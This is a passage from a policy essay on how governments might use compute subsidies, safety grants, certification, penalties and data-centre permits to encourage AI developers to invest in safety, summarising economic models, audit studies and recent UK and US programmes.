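Tiered access has far more influence over universities and small companies. A group that wants 2 million GPU-hours, worth $4 million, would very likely accept a $50,000 review if it had no other way to get them. But the number of hours is a poor guide to danger. Someone can train an openly available model to stop refusing harmful requests with a tiny fraction of the computing time used to build it, well within the lowest tier. A short question about which model applicants will start from and what they plan to change would catch some of these projects.

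The review also shouldn't drive away the people who study such dangers. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research organisation at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that he would give safety researchers a basic allocation with minimal paperwork. Whittlestone and colleagues would also give academics access to the leading companies' existing models through the public programme. Researchers could then test directly how a frontier model fails, which takes far less computing than training one.

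## Paying AI developers for safety and security

An agency that gives developers computing time can ask for a safety plan in return, but the computing time also helps them build more capable models. Whether a subsidy makes AI safer depends on how developers divide their resources between safety and performance, and on how their rivals respond.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers competing to produce a new AI system when a government or other outsider can change what they pay for compute. (This Jensen is not the one who studied Texas's tax breaks.)

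### Two uses for the same chips

Each developer buys compute at a price *r* per unit. It uses an amount Xₚ to improve performance and Xₛ to improve safety. Its performance *p* and safety *s* are

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α / p^θ.

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents β and α measure how quickly the results grow with compute. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the compute doubles performance. The exponent θ links the two equations. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe, so a developer that improves performance has to do more safety work to maintain the same level of safety.

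With two developers, the first wins the race with probability

q₁ = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

Safety *s* is expressed as odds. If *s* is 9, the odds are 9 to 1 that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, which is a probability of 9/10, or *s*/(1 + *s*) in general. In the main version of the model either developer can cause a disaster, so the probability that neither does is

σ = [s₁/(1 + s₁)] × [s₂/(1 + s₂)].

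In a second version only the winner can cause one. The prize is worth 1, and a disaster destroys the prize and costs each developer *d*. In the main version the first developer's expected payoff is therefore

u₁ = σ × q₁ − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xₛ + Xₚ).

The first term is the developer's chance of collecting the prize, the second is its expected loss from a disaster, and the third is its compute bill. The developer considers what it would lose in a disaster but ignores the harm to its rival and everyone else.

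Jensen and colleagues could not solve these equations with a general formula, so they used a computer to work out each developer's best reply to the other repeatedly until neither wanted to change. They checked their claims at many parameter values, so the results are patterns found in the model, not mathematical proofs.

### Cheaper compute for everyone

When the developers are identical, raising the price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. If a developer doubles both Xₛ and Xₚ, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When θ > α/β, the exponent is negative, so increasing both together makes the system more dangerous.

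In this example, α = β = 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1, and *d* = 0.5. The values of A and B give each developer starting safety odds of 9 to 1, which means a 19% chance of disaster. The government then halves the price of compute for both. The table shows the outcome for two values of θ. The third column is calculated by solving for the point where neither developer wants to change its spending.

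| θ | Safety odds if developers simply doubled both uses | Safety odds after they choose their own mix | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.7 to 1 | 10.1 to 1 | 17.2% |
| 2 | 6.4 to 1 | 8.5 to 1 | 20.0% |

The same subsidy lowers the risk in one case and raises it in the other. When θ is 2, the developers respond to the growing danger by using 2.1 times as much compute for safety as before and only 1.5 times as much for performance, but that isn't quite enough to offset it.

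Almost everything here depends on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues mention experiments in which helpful and harmless language models improved with size at similar rates. That would be encouraging, but making a chatbot harmless is very different from preventing the disasters the model is about.

Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, heard several Chinese developers argue that scarce compute makes AI less safe, because labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners and American chip restrictions leave less for testing (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). In the model, scarce compute would have this effect if θ were below α/β. But these developers want the restrictions lifted, and Graylin also found that Chinese labs generally treated safety as a matter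 of obeying regulations, so extra chips might not go to testing.

### Helping one developer

A government could instead subsidise a single developer. If *d* is positive and the subsidy is large enough, the chance of disaster falls towards zero. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer doesn't need to worry about performance and can spend its subsidised compute on safety.

A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely. Unless θ is low, the first reductions in one developer's price raise the risk, for much the same reason that cheaper compute for everyone does. The risk falls only once the rival has nearly stopped competing.

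The subsidies that governments can afford are likely to fall in the range where they might do harm. In most of Jensen and colleagues' illustrations, the subsidised developer pays half price, and they don't regard even that as an extremely large subsidy. Half of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 would be $110 billion, nearly three times what the CHIPS Act provided for factories.

The result also requires a fixed prize. If a better model is worth more even when no rival is close, as it surely is to a company with paying customers, the leader has a reason to keep spending on performance after its rivals drop out. Jensen and colleagues concede that the claim is then no longer strictly true.

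Suppose one developer gets more performance out of each chip (a higher B). When either developer can cause a disaster, which one to subsidise depends on θ. If θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety, and it is better to help the weaker one, because helping the stronger one widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to neglect safety. If θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety, and it is better to help the stronger one, because a wider lead takes some pressure off it. At the highest values of θ, however, the safest policy is to subsidise neither. If only the winner can cause a disaster, favouring the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

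Surprisingly, a government can make a disaster more likely by helping the more careful developer. Jensen and colleagues first define a careful developer as one that thinks safety is expensive, meaning that it believes A is low. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the careful developer is better when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, but often makes a disaster more likely when their beliefs are closer together. If either developer can cause a disaster, helping the careful one isn't guaranteed to be better even when their beliefs differ greatly.

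They also try defining a careful developer as one that expects to lose more from a disaster (a higher *d*). Under many parameter values, it is then safer to subsidise the reckless developer. A reckless developer that falls behind will sacrifice a lot of safety to catch up, whereas a careful one won't, so the government does better by removing the reckless developer's reason to hurry. This is a weak guide to policy because the model treats developers' attitudes as fixed, whereas a ministry that announced grants for the least careful company would give every company a reason to look careless.

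### Money that only safety work can use

These results all concern subsidies that developers can spend as they like. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises a follow-up by Jensen and the same co-authors, which compares three alternatives: a discount on compute used for safety research, a subsidy for developers certified to meet a safety threshold, and a penalty for those that fall short. All three do more for safety than a general compute subsidy. The subsidy for certified developers and the penalty can be much more effective than the discount, and cheaper for the safety they produce.

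A firm can use earmarked money to replace its own spending. Suppose a developer plans to spend $100 million on safety and $900 million on capability, and the government gives it $50 million for safety alone. The developer can spend the grant on safety, cut its own safety budget to $50 million, and move the other $50 million to capability. An auditor would find that the whole grant went to safety, but total safety spending would still be $100 million, while capability spending would have risen to $950 million. Sarvam's critics raised the same problem about subsidised chips, which can free a company's own chips for other work.

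A discount works a little better than a lump sum because it lowers the price of each additional unit of safety work. Suppose the government pays 20% of the cost. A firm that keeps its own spending at $100 million can now do $125 million of work, so the government's $25 million all goes to additional work. But a firm with a fixed list of safety projects still does $100 million of work, pays $80 million itself, and spends the $20 million it saves on other things. The government could pay only for spending above last year's level, though a firm that expects this will be tempted to spend less on safety in the baseline year.

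It is also hard to decide which work counts as safety research. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it refuse more harmful requests and also make it a better product. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. InnoCom's auditors in China often failed even to separate research from office costs.

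Because of this lack of visibility, outsiders could not verify whether OpenAI kept its best-known safety pledge. In 2023 the company promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team doing this research, that the team had never received close to that share.

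Even if every extra hour of compute goes to safety, it must be taken from another use while chips are scarce. Gan asks whether customers or capability research should give it up. Taking compute from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged, while taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety knowledge time to build up but delays better services. His answer depends on how much of the compute freed at the end of development could serve customers. If a grant agreement counts only safety hours, the developer makes this choice, and it will probably protect whichever use it thinks will help it win the race.

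A developer may also respond to better safety by going faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human experts. Racing labs put half their compute into capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, an assumption taken from another group's scenario. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, the chance would fall to 63%. But lower danger makes speed more attractive, so the labs raise capability research to 61% of their compute and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%, which cancels about a quarter of the gain. In this model, a subsidy for better safety tools would still be worthwhile, but less valuable than the tools alone would suggest.

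### Why certification does better, in theory

Under the certified subsidy in Jensen's follow-up, a third party audits a developer's spending plans, and the developer gets a subsidy on all its spending if the plans reach the required level of safety. The auditor judges how safe the developer will be after receiving the money, rather than how careful it has been so far. This avoids subsidizing a careful company only for it or its rivals to become less careful in response.

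Penalties work through the same comparison. In the invented example below, two developers choose whether to be careful, and the numbers are one developer's payoffs.

| Developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 2 |
| Cuts corners | 12 | 5 |
| Cuts corners and pays a penalty of 4 | 8 | 1 |

Without the penalty, each developer earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so both cut corners and each earns 5. The penalty makes being careful more profitable whatever the rival does, so both are careful, each earns 10, and neither pays the penalty. Developers might therefore welcome a penalty that also binds their competitors, as Jensen's summary suggests. Paying each developer a subsidy of 4 for being careful would change their behaviour just as well, but it would cost the government 8.

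### What a certifier could check

The auditor in the model can tell whether a developer will reach the threshold. Nobody knows how to measure the odds that a frontier AI system will cause a disaster, so a real auditor would have to use some other measure.

Many safety test scores would be a poor basis for payment because they largely reflect a model's general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave dozens of language models standard capability tests and combined each model's results into one score. They then compared that score with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety results rose closely with general capability, including those on widely used tests of truthfulness and ethics. On a test of hazardous knowledge, the relationship was reversed, with more capable models posing more risk.

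A grant that paid for a higher truthfulness score would therefore reward a developer for training a more capable model, which it would do anyway. The certifier could instead pay only for points above the score that the model's capability predicts. If models of similar capability usually score 80 and this one scores 84, the certifier would pay for four points. That removes the automatic reward for capability, but the developer could still train the model for the test.

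Conditions about what a developer does are easier to verify than claims about how its model will behave.

| Condition | What an inspector can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Who can reach the model's weights; whether hired hackers can steal them | Whether a better attacker would succeed |
| Access for outside evaluators | Whether they got the model, tools and time the agreement specifies | Whether they looked for the right dangers |
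| Incident reports | Whether reports arrived on time and match logs and staff accounts | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| A claim that the model is safe | Test results and the developer's reasoning | How the model behaves in situations nobody tested |

An agency should pay for prompt and complete incident reports, not for a low number of incidents, because paying for a low number would reward developers for not reporting them. The agency also needs ways to inspect developers without seeing their trade secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists hardware that would let companies prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing proprietary information. Its inclusion as a research priority suggests that it is still far from routine use.

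Security has the longest record of inspection to learn from. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. It concluded that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement, and that weakness in any of these leads to gaps in compliance.

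Many of the examples are failures to check compliance properly. The payment card industry certifies companies partly on the basis of automated scans, but independent researchers found that some scanners missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious security flaws received certificates. The federal office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose sharply. Federal approval of cloud providers was so slow that some agencies used unapproved services. The government's cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than ten years without an update, long enough for frontier AI to change beyond recognition.

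Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regime produced the best security, because there is little public data on how well the companies in each were protected. Their study is much better evidence about how certification fails than about how much it improves safety. As in any other scheme, a developer will also fake compliance if that costs less than complying.

### Grants for outside safety researchers

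Governments can avoid some of these difficulties by paying researchers outside the leading companies. The clearest case is Britain's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the project. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million in July 2025. In February 2026 the total reached £27 million and the first 60 projects, in eight countries, received grants, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government planned a second round for that summer.

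Grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing time and advice from UK AISI's scientists. If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000.

In this scheme, the developers give money to the public programme. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are also among the backers. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects are selected (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). That is easier to believe when OpenAI is one of many donors than if it were the only one, but the people running the programme still have some reason not to embarrass donors if they hope for more gifts.

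Much of this work probably would not have happened without the grants. UK AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions, so many researchers wanted funding for this work and could not have sold the results. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. If UK AISI kept its reviewers' rankings, it could later test whether the grants made a difference using the method Howell applied to energy start-ups, although with only about 40 rejected finalists, the estimate would be rough at best.

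The sums are tiny compared with the industry they are meant to influence. OpenAI takes in £27 million about every four hours at its reported revenue rate. Two smaller schemes also fund outsiders. UK AISI has awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on (UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*). The AI company Thinking Machines Lab offers credits of up to $50,000 on its model-training service for safety research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026)). These credits are hard to divert to another purpose because they only work on that service.

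None of these grants requires developers to adopt what the researchers find. Developers will adopt a cheap method on their own if it also improves the product, but they will need some other incentive to adopt one that slows a model down. That again raises the question of what a government can offer a company that doesn't need its money.

### Land and permits in return for security

On 14 January 2025, a few days before leaving office, President Biden signed an order offering AI developers land they needed for large data centres. The order required the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three federal sites. Developers would lease the land, pay for construction and supply enough clean power to match their use. They would also have to meet security requirements and help the government evaluate the national security risks of the models they developed there.

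President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before any developer had time to build under it. His replacement order speeds up permits for large data centres, allows financial support for them and keeps the offer of federal land, but it drops the security and evaluation conditions that the government had asked for in return. The next day the Energy Department named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

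The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had proposed a similar exchange in its response to a government request for ideas that February. In its proposed Special Compute Zones, federal agencies would help companies build data centres of at least 5 gigawatts, each needing as much electricity as several nuclear power stations produce. The government would shorten environmental reviews, help finance new power plants and use the Defense Production Act to move data centres up the queue for scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers. In return, companies would have to protect their models well enough to withstand foreign intelligence services.

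IFP bases its case on a market failure. A company that pays for that level of security, and accepts the delay, falls behind rivals that don't, while most of the benefit of keeping a powerful model from a hostile government goes to the country as a whole. Help with land and power would make the security worth paying for for the company.

Benefits such as faster permits suit the leading developers much better than cash. If a new data centre would raise a company's annual revenue of $70 billion by 10%, opening it six months sooner would bring forward $3.5 billion in sales. The faster permit might require only some officials' time, while a cash grant of that size would use up nearly a tenth of the CHIPS Act's factory budget.

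But the government has to enforce the security conditions after the data centre is running, when it has already delivered the permit and the power line. Closing a 5-gigawatt site over a failed inspection would be about as hard as bankrupting a factory that missed its jobs target. The lease could raise the rent for each month a company is out of compliance, a smaller but more believable threat. IFP also wants the government to keep helping with staff vetting, security design and practice attacks. The government could withdraw that help from a company with poor security, but this would make the company's security worse.

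The requirements are unfinished. IFP would start from existing federal standards for defence contractors and cloud services, but it says these don't fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers.

### Speed, refusal and the alternative of a law

IFP's plan would help American companies build bigger data centres sooner, and many people worried about AI think development is already too fast. In Gan's model of the race, the danger comes largely from speed. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its compute cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, and adding a common limit on capability research cuts it to 4.1%. A permit that lets all labs move faster works against that limit. Supporters can reply that the companies will build anyway, perhaps abroad, and that a data centre with strong security is better than one without. That is a fair reason to attach security conditions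 to permits the government would have granted anyway. But letting labs move faster in exchange for those conditions is justified only if the security is worth more than the lost time, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

The companies that most need security conditions may decline them. RAND's second option would make security a requirement for selling AI to the federal government, as it already is for cloud services. Mitch and colleagues rate its coverage and likely compliance below those of a mandatory regime, because developers can stay out and officials may weaken the rules to attract them. A developer that already planned excellent security would accept at once, but a careless one might decide that the contract isn't worth the changes it would have to make.

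One company acting carefully reduces risk much less than a rule that covers every company. In Gan's model of three labs, when one lab cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three together, its rivals slow down only partly, and the reduction in risk is 27% of what it would be if all three made the cut. The exact share means little, because the model assumes identical labs and no government trying to recruit the others, but a voluntary scheme that attracts only one of three leading developers faces the same problem.

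A law would bind every developer and cost the Treasury much less than subsidies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares the two approaches in a model of one AI provider selling to competing firms. The provider may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. Subsidies and minimum standards both raise the investment, but subsidies cost public money, and strict standards cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The model covers errors such as toxic answers and bad advice, not catastrophes. When the risk is catastrophic, the public may want a provider that can't meet the standard to leave the market.

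RAND's legally binding regime would cover every developer of high-risk models and could suspend the operations of those that failed to meet its requirements. Mitch and colleagues expect it to achieve the most security but also to place the heaviest burden on the industry. It would also need an act of Congress. In late 2026, the United States instead had a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord carries no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish the auditors' findings.

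The case for paying developers is stronger where lawmakers don't yet know what to require. For decades, America's electricity companies set their own reliability standards through an industry body, and some companies ignored them. After the 2003 blackout, Congress gave that body the power to punish violations, and it enforced standards that engineers were already using. A government could pay a few AI developers to try out defences against foreign intelligence services, let inspectors learn which ones work, and then require those of every developer. Because developers would know that requirements would follow, some would join the trials to influence the rules, and others would have a reason to report that the most expensive defences hadn't worked.
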